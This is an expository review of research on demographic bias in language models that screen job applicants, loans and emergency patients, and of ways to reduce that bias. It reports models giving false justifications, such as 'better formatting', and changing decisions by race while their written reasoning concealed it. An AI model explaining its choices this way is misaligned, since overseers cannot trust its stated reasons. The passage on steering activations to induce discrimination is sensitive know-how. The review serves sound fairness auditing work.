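None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White-coded names. Seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, two more did so weakly but not significantly after correction for testing 14 models, and four showed no clear gap. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models with gender results favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

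GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but almost equally in both directions. A candidate can therefore lose an interview because of their name even when no group loses out overall. The name may not have caused some of these changes, however. Gao and colleagues turned off random sampling, but hosted models can still give different answers to identical text.

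Gao and colleagues compare the 2.12-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's callback rates with a 1.6-point gap in a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies. Others quote 2.1 points from the same experiment, so "larger than the human gap" is too strong. The base rate matters more than this comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo selected 91% of candidates, so the callback rate for Black-coded names was still about 98% of the rate for White-coded names, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the model rejected about 10% of candidates with Black-coded names and 8% of those with White-coded names, a rejection rate roughly a quarter higher. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap was only about a point wider, at 3.2 points, but it gave White-coded names a 50% advantage in callbacks because very few applicants received one.

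Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between model generations. I'd be careful with that claim, partly because the older generation consists of one model. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected during post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds to people. This is plausible, but the audit didn't compare models before and after that stage. Release date also explains only part of the variation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had almost none.

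### Salaries, scores and the wording of a résumé

A second hiring audit found the opposite gender bias, even in some of the same models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the prompt described a recruiter under time pressure or a senior expert with fairness training. In the recruiter's role, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men, although it had favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' interviews.

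The versions also differed in wording. A woman's résumé might call her "empathetic" and a "people manager", while a man's might call him "decisive" and a "technical lead". To separate the effect of wording from that of name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and added crossed versions, which put a man's name, title and pronouns above the female-coded wording and the reverse. The total gap is the sum of the two effects. For DeepSeek in the recruiter's role, the gap was 2.50%, with 1.47% from the name, title and pronouns and 1.03% from the wording. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.62%, with −0.41% from the name, title and pronouns, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and 1.03% from the wording. The apparent conflict between the two audits therefore mostly disappears for GPT-4o-mini, because it estimated higher salaries for people described with words like "decisive",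 which appeared in the men's résumés.

Whether that counts as discrimination is arguable. "Technical lead" could be evidence of technical skill, and a recruiter may reasonably respond to it. But Keita and colleagues cite research on recommendation letters which finds that people tend to describe women as warm and men as forceful. A model that suggests higher salaries for people described as forceful will therefore suggest lower pay for women on average, even if it doesn't react to gender itself.

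*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Part of the audit compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, groups protected under India's constitution, with other surnames. It found no significant difference overall, but some individual scores differed sharply. For one IT job, GPT-oss-120b gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 on the same qualifications. Such cases don't establish a pattern, because they were picked out afterwards and some ran in the opposite direction.

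The order of the résumés had a much clearer effect. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. Nemotron and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. Roy and colleagues also cite a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects under study. An auditor who always put the White candidate first would therefore mistake the effect of order for an effect of race.

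An audit's findings can also depend on whether the model gives a score or a yes/no answer. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but in yes/no mode the model shortlisted every version every time. A yes/no audit such as Gao and colleagues' could therefore miss a racial penalty of the same size. A penalty in the score harms candidates only once an employer sets a cutoff or ranks them, but the harm may then be large.

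### Choosing the better candidate

Choosing candidates at random would pass any of these audits, but equal treatment is worth little from a screener that can't recognise a good candidate. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the better-qualified candidate. They started from real job advertisements and had language models write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then altered these résumés by removing one, two or three required qualifications or adding the same number of preferred ones. In each resulting pair, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more, and was therefore the right choice. The nine models tested could pick either candidate or decline to choose.

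When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90%, and Llama-3.3-70B in 44% to 50%. With a difference of three qualifications, accuracy rose to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 76% to 88% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most errors were failures to choose, which take up an employer's time but don't cause anyone to be rejected. Still, Llama-3.3-70B showed almost no racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, and an employer who read only that audit might well have chosen it.

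Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of résumés with equal qualifications but different signs of race and gender, where the right response was to decline to choose. For software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 18%. Models that chose anyway sometimes gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had much the same format. When the models had to choose, they tended to select White men at the lowest rates, though GPT-5 was close to even. Gao and colleagues, using a different kind of test, found a difference in the same direction for models after 2023.

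These accuracy figures are probably too high for real hiring. Few real applicants have all of a rival's qualifications plus one more, and employers usually have to weigh one strength against another. When Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, accuracy fell by nine points on average.

### Emergency patients

Medical audits often state the patient's group outright instead of implying it with a name. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the largest such study, used 500 synthetic emergency cases. Each case had a control version with no demographic details and 23 versions that added a description such as Black, unhoused, high-income or transgender. For every version, nine models judged how urgent the case was, what tests to run, whether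 to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment, which produced 432,000 answers in total.

The final study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026), it tested nine models on 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions, and collected over 1.7 million answers. Both the final study and its earlier version found that the models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment more often for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients.

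The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for an unhoused patient than for the control. Differences in urgency scores were much smaller. Only two of the nine models showed a significant difference, and Llama-3.1-70B raised the urgency score of Black patients by 2.7%. Models also recommended more advanced scans for high-income patients and fewer tests for low-income ones.

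Unlike a name on a loan application, some of these descriptions can be relevant to good medical care. A homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed when a patient with a warm home doesn't. So a difference from the control isn't necessarily a mistake. Extra care isn't always a benefit either, since admission and invasive treatment carry risks. Differences in scans are harder to defend, because a patient's income has no bearing on whether a CT scan would find a bleed.

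The models also gave a single answer to each complete case description, whereas a triage nurse asks questions and revises the assessment. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the investigators planned to simulate multistep conversations and test models in hospitals.

Newer triage studies report different results. Morla and colleagues cite EQUITRIAGE, an audit that swapped the patient's gender in cases based on emergency department records and found measurable differences in the models' decisions. Their own benchmark, AgentFairBench, found no significant effect in triage, but it used only 12 triage cases, and its results are easy to misread without some statistics.

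### Six groups and a noisy model

AgentFairBench presents each file under six different names, typical of White, Black and Hispanic men and women. An obvious measure of bias is the spread, the highest of the six scores minus the lowest. Models give varying answers to identical text, so one has to compare the spread with this noise. Morla and colleagues did this incorrectly in an early draft. They divided the six-group spread by the difference between two runs of an identical file, got about 2.4, and interpreted the result as substantial bias.

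The trouble is that six numbers spread out further than two, whatever they measure. Roll two fair dice and they differ by 1.94 on average. Roll six and the highest exceeds the lowest by 4.12 on average, over twice as much, though all the dice are alike. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the chance that a single score is at or below *x*, the expected spread of *k* scores is

$$E[R_k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[\,1 - F(x)^k - (1 - F(x))^k\,\right] dx.$$

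The bracket is the chance that *x* lies between the lowest and highest scores, since the two subtracted terms are the chances that all *k* scores fall below *x* or all fall above it. Adding this up over every *x* gives the average distance from lowest to highest. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that distance is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. The ratio is about 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent bias in the draft came from the difference in the number of scores.

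Yes/no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves a file in 90% of runs, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs fail to be unanimous 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ = 47% of the time. Anyone who tries six names on a file and compares how often the six decisions differ with how often two runs disagree will therefore seem to find discrimination, even in a model that ignores names. The remedy is to compare six runs with different names to six runs on an identical file. Morla and colleagues now use repeated calls on identical files to estimate how far six scores would spread from noise alone.

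Researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each of 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction style separately. In the 23 combinations with a usable noise estimate, the median spread between groups was 0.88 times what noise would produce. Two combinations had spreads clearly larger than noise, but the same groups did not consistently come out ahead in either.

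In a second test, which gave a different result, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six group labels within each file 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups had averages as far apart as the real ones. After they corrected for the number of tests, four of the 34 combinations still showed a difference, all in hiring. In all four, names typical of White men had the lowest average, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group.

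Both tests can be right. Suppose a model takes two points off every file with a certain kind of name, while its scores vary by ten points from run to run. The two-point penalty will be hard to distinguish from random variation in any one file, but it will show up in an average over enough files. AgentFairBench had 24 hiring files and just 12 each for lending and triage, so the lack of a significant result for lending gives a bank little reassurance.

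The selection rates are just as fragile. One combination failed the four-fifths test. When told to decide directly, Sonnet advanced files with White men's names in 24 of 48 runs (50.0%) and files with Black women's names in 31 of 48 (64.6%), a ratio of 0.77. Each rate is based on 24 files, run twice each. One more yes for the White men would have raised the ratio to 0.81, enough to pass.

This benchmark tests agents only in a loose sense, because each test is a single call to a model. The instructions range from asking for a direct decision, through step-by-step reasoning and an imagined debate between an advocate and a sceptic, to letting the model request more information. No second agent takes part in the debate, and no tool runs. When the model requests information, the software records the request and returns nothing. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model requests more evidence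 for some groups than for others, but it can't detect bias that enters through a credit database's reply. Haiku requested more information for 16.7% of hiring files with Black women's names and 8.3% of those with White women's names, a difference well within chance. Morla and colleagues had predicted that disparities would grow as the instructions became more agent-like. The disparities mostly didn't grow, though the researchers admit that the test was too small to refute the prediction.

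### When models confer

Some systems have several models discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three different models on two standard datasets. The models used one to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 and the other to predict whether a German bank customer was a bad credit risk. Each model gave an answer with reasons, then read the others' answers and revised its own until all three agreed or five rounds had passed.

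Madigan and colleagues measured bias mainly as the difference in accuracy between men and women. For income, three of their groups behaved quite differently:

| Models in the group | Bias of each alone | Bias of the group, in two styles of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
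| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its own. Across all the simulations, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit relative to a single model. In the worst 5% of comparisons, it raised the gap by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a bank can't infer how the group will behave by testing the models one by one.

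That conclusion seems right to me, but "emergent bias" is too strong a term for the first row of the table, where every member already had a gap of about 0.11. The increase is also small. The income test covered 488 people, and if about a third were women, changing the predictions for three women would move the gap from 0.115 to 0.133. The table has no error margins, so we can't tell whether the increase is more than luck.

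A model can treat everyone identically and still be more accurate for one group than another. If 10% of women and 30% of men in a dataset earn over the threshold, a model that answers "no" for everyone is right about 90% of the women and 70% of the men, an accuracy gap of 0.20. Madigan and colleagues compared different people, not the same person under two names, so their figures reflect both the models' behaviour and differences in the data.

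Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, took more control by planting the bias themselves. Agents predicted whether students would pass a course, and hidden instructions told some of them to favour women, or men, in borderline cases. Wu and colleagues compared the predicted failure rates with those from a run without these instructions. Their measure adds the fall in the favoured group's rate to the rise in the other group's. If the agents predict that 30% of each sex will fail without the instructions, and instructions to favour women change this to 20% of women and 35% of men, the score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

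In the largest system, one agent explained patterns in the data, then a second agent and a conventional statistical model each made a prediction. If the predictions agreed, the system used the statistical model's figure; otherwise, a third agent acted as judge. With Gemini 3, instructing one agent at a time to favour women on the mathematics course gave scores of 0.103, 0.077 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188. Instructing all three at once gave 0.366, nearly double that total.

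Wu and colleagues present this as a general tendency of agents to amplify each other's bias, but their results are mixed. In the same system, the joint effect also exceeded the sum of the separate effects for GPT-5.4 (0.103 against 0.070), but it fell short of the sum for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+. It also fell short for Gemini 3 in a simpler system with only the explaining and predicting agents, where the separate effects were 0.228 and 0.476 and the joint effect was 0.497.

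The more useful finding for a bank may be the statistical model. With one biased agent, the predictor, the larger system had a score 74% lower on average than the simpler one. The protection weakened once every agent was biased, because more disagreements then went to a judge with the same instructions. A bank could likewise check a loan agent against an ordinary credit scorecard, provided that whoever settles the disagreements doesn't share the agent's faults. (A real agent's bias probably wouldn't come from an explicit order, so the sizes of these effects say little about lending.)

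### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. An audit result applies only to the version tested, so a bank needs a new audit if its supplier replaces the model.

The prompt can affect how much bias a test finds, even when the model and the résumé stay the same. Keita and colleagues told models to base the salary "on the name only", although the prompt still contained the whole résumé. For GPT-3.5 in the recruiter's role, this roughly doubled the salary gap between genders, from $1,130 to $2,297, and it widened the gap in eight of ten combinations of model and role. Because the instruction points the model to the name, it is best seen as a stress test. Keita and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt described a realistic company.

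The direction of a gap can depend on the job. Castleman and colleagues found that models' usual preference for women and Black candidates shrank or reversed for a sales position that required German. An average over many occupations can hide this, so employers need results for the specific job they are filling.

Names also complicate these tests because they can signal more than race. When Morla and colleagues had a model infer race and social class from their names, it identified the intended race almost perfectly, and its inferences about class split along the same racial lines. AgentFairBench uses only five names per group, too few to separate a reaction to the group from a reaction to a particular name. Keita and colleagues used hundreds per group but paired them with titles, and "Mrs." signals marriage as well as gender. Using it instead of "Ms." widened GPT-3.5's salary gap by $570.

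Models may not recognise the group that the auditor means to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the race of the person in each profile. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they said they couldn't tell. So a "Black–White gap" in such a study may be a difference between candidates whose background is obvious to the model and candidates whose background is unknown to it. Many real applicants of every race have names that reveal little about their background.

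Even with perfectly chosen names, a paired audit would miss a great deal because it holds everything else in the file constant. Ms Marsh's application would be refused under any name, so the audit would find no difference even if missing closing dates affected one ethnic group far more than others. Detecting that disparity requires comparing error rates across ethnic groups among real applicants, using the bank's data, which most researchers don't have.

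## Experiments on reducing bias

After an audit finds a gap, a company can try to close it at several points between the application file and the decision. A bank that rents a model over the internet can change what it sends the model and how it uses the answer, but retraining the model or altering its internal states requires access to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

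| Method | What changes | Who can usually apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and other signals | The file the model receives | Deployer or application developer |
| Instructions not to discriminate | The prompt | Application developer, or a deployer that writes its own prompts |
| Further training | The model's weights | Model developer; others if the weights are public or the developer sells a tuning service |
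| Changing internal states | The numbers inside the model while it runs | Model developer, or anyone running an open-weight model |
| Adjusting outputs | Cutoffs, ties and rankings | Deployer |
| Using several models | Which models take part and how their answers combine | Application developer |

### Taking out the name

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared two of these methods in a Japanese setting. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for two jobs per résumé. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average than those with male names. A filter that replaced the name with a placeholder nearly eliminated this advantage, reducing it by 0.135 points from a baseline of 0.139 in that part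 of the analysis.

This result is less informative than it looks, because only the name differed between the versions. Removing it made the two prompts identical, so any remaining gap had to be noise. About 17% of the paired scores still differed. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the files with a placeholder, which is a practical problem. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a clash with the model's safety filter. A more ordinary label, such as a case number, might avoid them.

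Removing names barely reduces accuracy, since a name doesn't indicate skill or income. A loan agent needs the applicant's identity to fetch a credit file, but ordinary software could do the lookup and identify the applicant to the model only by a case number.

### What the file still gives away

The rest of the file contains proxies, pieces of information that correlate with group membership. Suppose 20% of a bank's applicants belong to a minority, and 60% of them live in one postcode area, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among 100 applicants, 12 from the minority and 8 others live there, so an applicant from that area has a 60% chance of belonging to the minority, up from 20% for applicants overall. A second clue that is three times as common in the minority, and otherwise unrelated to postcode, raises the chance to 82%. Career gaps are a similar proxy for gender, because women more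 often leave paid work to care for children.

A model can penalise people for their postcode without working out which group they belong to, for instance if its training text links the neighbourhood with unpaid debts. The same is true of the wording of men's and women's résumés.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how well a language model can guess a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a résumé without a name. They wrote one résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how often guesses of a group are right with the share of that group's members correctly identified, and has a maximum of 1. For ethnicity, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.13 without these details and about 0.97 with languages alone.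 For gender, adding languages didn't help, but adding activities raised the score from 0.47 to 0.77, and adding all four kinds of detail raised it to 0.98.

The details also affected decisions. Across 18 models, résumés suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women did worst. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary résumés. Some details may also be relevant to the job, since membership of a robotics club could indicate technical interest. But when a further test of four models varied only the language, the Chinese version won most often, although no job required a particular language.

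Removing proxies can discard more useful information than removing names. An employer loses little by deleting hobbies from a résumé, but needs to know which languages an interpreter speaks, and a mortgage lender needs a property's location to value it. To decide which details to remove, a company needs to know which ones contribute to the disparity. *PopResume* (2026) points out that name-swap tests can't show this, because inserting a new name into a résumé breaks the natural links between a person's group and the rest of their history.

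### Telling the model not to discriminate

An early experiment suggested that adding a sentence or two to the prompt could remove most of a language model's bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, all at the AI company Anthropic, used a language model to write 70 yes/no questions about people, on subjects from small-business loans to organ transplants. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 versions, and recorded the probability that Anthropic's model Claude 2.0 would answer yes to each.

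Their discrimination score is roughly the average of

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where *p* is the probability of a yes for the person in question and *p*₀ is the probability for a 60-year-old white man in the same situation. The logarithms keep differences visible when nearly everyone gets a yes. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 would turn a 50% chance into 73%.

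Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues then added to the prompt either a statement that discrimination was illegal or an instruction to decide as if the personal details had been removed. Each addition reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance of a favourable decision into 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model hadn't started giving everyone the same answer. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model's decisions were good.

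Rewriting the questions in another style, such as an emotional one, affected the score about as much as changing the instruction did. Different wording might therefore bring back discrimination that an instruction had reduced.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four anti-discrimination instructions on real résumés from information technology, changing the names to signal race and gender. With short prompts the instructions worked, and the racial gap in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points in four open models. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included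 a description of Meta.

Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gap, but deleting that language did not remove it.

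The models' explanations wouldn't have given a manager any reason to suspect bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, so they were only a step closer to real hiring. But the results show that an employer can't assume an instruction that works on a bare prompt will also work in the finished product.

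In the Japanese experiment, an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the average advantage for women from 0.162 to 0.137 points. Hoffstedde and colleagues estimate the instruction's own effect at −0.023 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.068 to +0.021. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with a reduction of about two-fifths, but they rule out the instruction eliminating the gap, at least for the one wording tested.

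Asking for reasons does not reliably reduce bias either. In head-to-head comparisons, when Tan and colleagues asked models to give a short explanation before each verdict, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models improved and others got worse.

### Training the model further

Developers can also train a model on more examples so that the desired behaviour no longer depends on an instruction, but this training can change other behaviour too. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training by having them choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. Post-training made the models better at choosing people whose skills and experience matched the job, but it reduced the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points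 relative to younger ones.

The researchers could trace the age bias to a single training stage because Olmo, the model family they studied, has public intermediate versions. The bias came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also improved the model's judgement of qualifications more than any other stage, so a developer who removed it to protect older applicants would lose much of the accuracy too.

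The training method can affect bias even when the starting model is the same. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that software can use to match people with jobs. Training one of them by knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's outputs, lowered its score by 0.18 on a gender-fairness measure, where a lower score means more bias.

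Neither experiment tested training meant to make hiring fairer, so they are evidence of the side effects of other training, not evidence that fairness training fails. By contrast, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general models with one built for hiring and concluded that a well-designed model can be both fair and accurate. This is a counterexample to the idea that fairness always requires sacrificing accuracy, but a comparison of different models can't isolate the effect of the training.

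### Changing the model's internal states

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every piece of the text. Researchers can calculate the difference between the average activation for files with White-coded names and the average for files with Black-coded names. The result is a direction along which the model's activations differ by race. Activation steering changes the model's behaviour by moving activations along such a direction while the model runs.

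Karvonen and Marks used it to remove the difference between groups. At each layer they replaced the activation *v* with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Here *u* is the racial direction, scaled to length 1, and *v* · *u* measures how far the activation *v* lies along it. *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 6 and 2, then *b* is 4, and a file at 5.5 moves down by 1.5. Every file ends up at 4 along *u*, and the part of its activation at right angles to *u* doesn't change. The researchers made a second correction, for gender.

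Karvonen and Marks took the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios and applied them to the real résumés with company descriptions. The gaps that had remained despite the instructions usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when an alumni group served as a proxy for race. The models had favoured anonymous résumés that mentioned a group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over ones that mentioned Georgetown or Emory, and the correction removed most of the difference. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan only about halved racial bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

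The change lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still recognises the better applicant, so an employer would want to run a test like Castleman and colleagues' pairs of stronger and weaker candidates before and after the change.

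### Equal approvals, different internals

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, used steering to look for racial differences that an ordinary audit would miss. Their preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, describes 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a White-coded name and the other a Black-coded name. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with White-coded names and 27.13% of those with Black-coded names. It approved one application and rejected the other in only 22 pairs, favouring the White-coded name in 12 and the Black-coded name in 10. McNemar's statistic for this split is about 0.05, far below the 3.84 that would suggest a preference.

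The model's activations differed between White-coded and Black-coded applications. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activation for each White-coded application from that for the matching Black-coded application, at the point in the text where the model produces its decision, and averaged the results. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then fell to about 8 in the last layer. The difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew between those layers mostly because the activations themselves grew.

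To find out whether the difference could affect a decision, they added it back:

$$\tilde{h} = h + d\,\alpha\,\mu$$

In this formula, *h* is the activation at some layer and *μ* is the average difference at that layer. Setting *d* to +1 pushes the application towards the Black-coded average, and −1 pushes it towards the White-coded average. The multiplier *α* sets the strength, up to 40.

The researchers took 32 applications with White-coded names that the model had approved and pushed them towards the Black-coded average. The strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into refusals when applied in layers 18 to 24 of the model's 48. Pushes in early or late layers had little effect. But when they took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, a multiplier of 10 was enough to reverse every approval. They conclude that the late layers still contain racial information relevant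 to the decision, although by then the model has stopped responding to it.

The effect was asymmetric. Pushing refused applications with Black-coded names towards the White-coded average produced hardly any approvals. Qwen2.5-14B, which also approved both groups at similar rates, had the opposite asymmetry. Steering it worked best on applications with Black-coded names, and worked in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering mostly disrupted the output. Equal approval rates therefore don't show whether a model has such an asymmetry or in which direction.

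These pushes were very large. At a multiplier of 40, the researchers added forty times the average difference between the two groups, or roughly 40% of the activation's own size. No change of name would shift the activation that far. The researchers got far fewer reversals when they repeated the test with differences between names of the same race, which suggests that race matters more than the mere change of name. But the same-race differences were also much smaller, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. A better comparison would have been a vector unrelated to race, scaled to the same length as the difference between the two groups. Similarly, the difference from layer 46 may have needed a smaller multiplier just because it was longer.

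Tripathy and Buckmann also report that someone could deliberately make the model discriminate despite its equal approval rates, so an ordinary audit offers little protection against misuse.

### Is a hidden difference a bias?

If bias means a difference in how a system treats people or in the outcomes they get, Gemma's internal difference is not bias. Any system that handles names well probably has an internal difference like this. Similarly, a loan officer who recognises a name as Nigerian but gives this no weight has done nothing wrong.

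A second officer might believe that Nigerians are bad borrowers and judge their applications fairly only because a manager is watching. His decisions match the first officer's, but most people would call him biased because they expect his decisions to change when the manager leaves. Gemma resembles him in that moving its activations along the difference between racial groups can change a lending decision, but it is much less clear that anything in normal use would move them that far.

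Karvonen and Marks's results are more worrying on this point, because adding the kind of company description any employer might use was enough to create a gap. They also tested Gemma-3 12B, and the gap there favoured Black candidates, whereas in the mortgage test pushing the model towards the Black-coded average led to refusals. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that a hidden difference is a poor guide to which group will lose out.

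It seems better to treat the hidden difference as a risk of bias than as bias that has already occurred. That risk gives a bank reason to audit the model with the prompts it will use, and to repeat the audit when those prompts change. Tripathy and Buckmann would also have regulators require tests of the model's internal states. A bank that rents a closed model would need the developer's cooperation to run those tests.

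### Adjusting the outputs

A company can also change how it uses the model's answers, starting with its cutoffs, without changing the model itself. In Tan and colleagues' shortlisting test, all 41 résumés for a job had the same qualifications and should have tied for the top score. But for the average demographic group, at least one résumé reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs.

An employer who interviews only the top scorer would reject an applicant who scores 85 if another scores 86. An employer who treats scores within five points as a tie could interview both or draw lots. This would cancel out a small penalty for a name or a hobby, but it would also ignore small differences in merit, and a one-point penalty could still drop an applicant just below the band.

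It would be unwise to leave ties to the model when ordinary software can apply a fixed band every time. Castleman and colleagues found that smaller open models were no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse, at declining to choose between equally qualified candidates. They suspect that training models to answer questions decisively has made them less likely to abstain.

Giving one group a bonus or a separate cutoff could equalise selection rates directly, but two people with the same file would then get different decisions, as with separate debt limits for loans. A model update could also turn the bonus into a new bias, since Gao and colleagues found that the direction of the racial gap changed between generations of OpenAI models.

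### Asking other models

If one model is biased, others might outvote it. Suppose each of three models wrongly marks down 20% of minority applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104,$$

so voting roughly halves the problem. If all three mark down the same people, the figure stays at 20%.

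*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested voting as a way to reduce models' preference for résumés written by AI over those written by people. Combining each model's vote with those of two small models that had little of this preference reduced the bias from 82% to 30% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 23% for Llama-3.3-70B. The method depended on finding models with little of the bias. It also let two very small models outvote a much more capable one whenever they agreed, including on which candidate was better.

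Models without the same fault may be hard to find. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 employers that used randomly chosen models and each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, but the similarity between models limits what an employer can gain from a second model's opinion.

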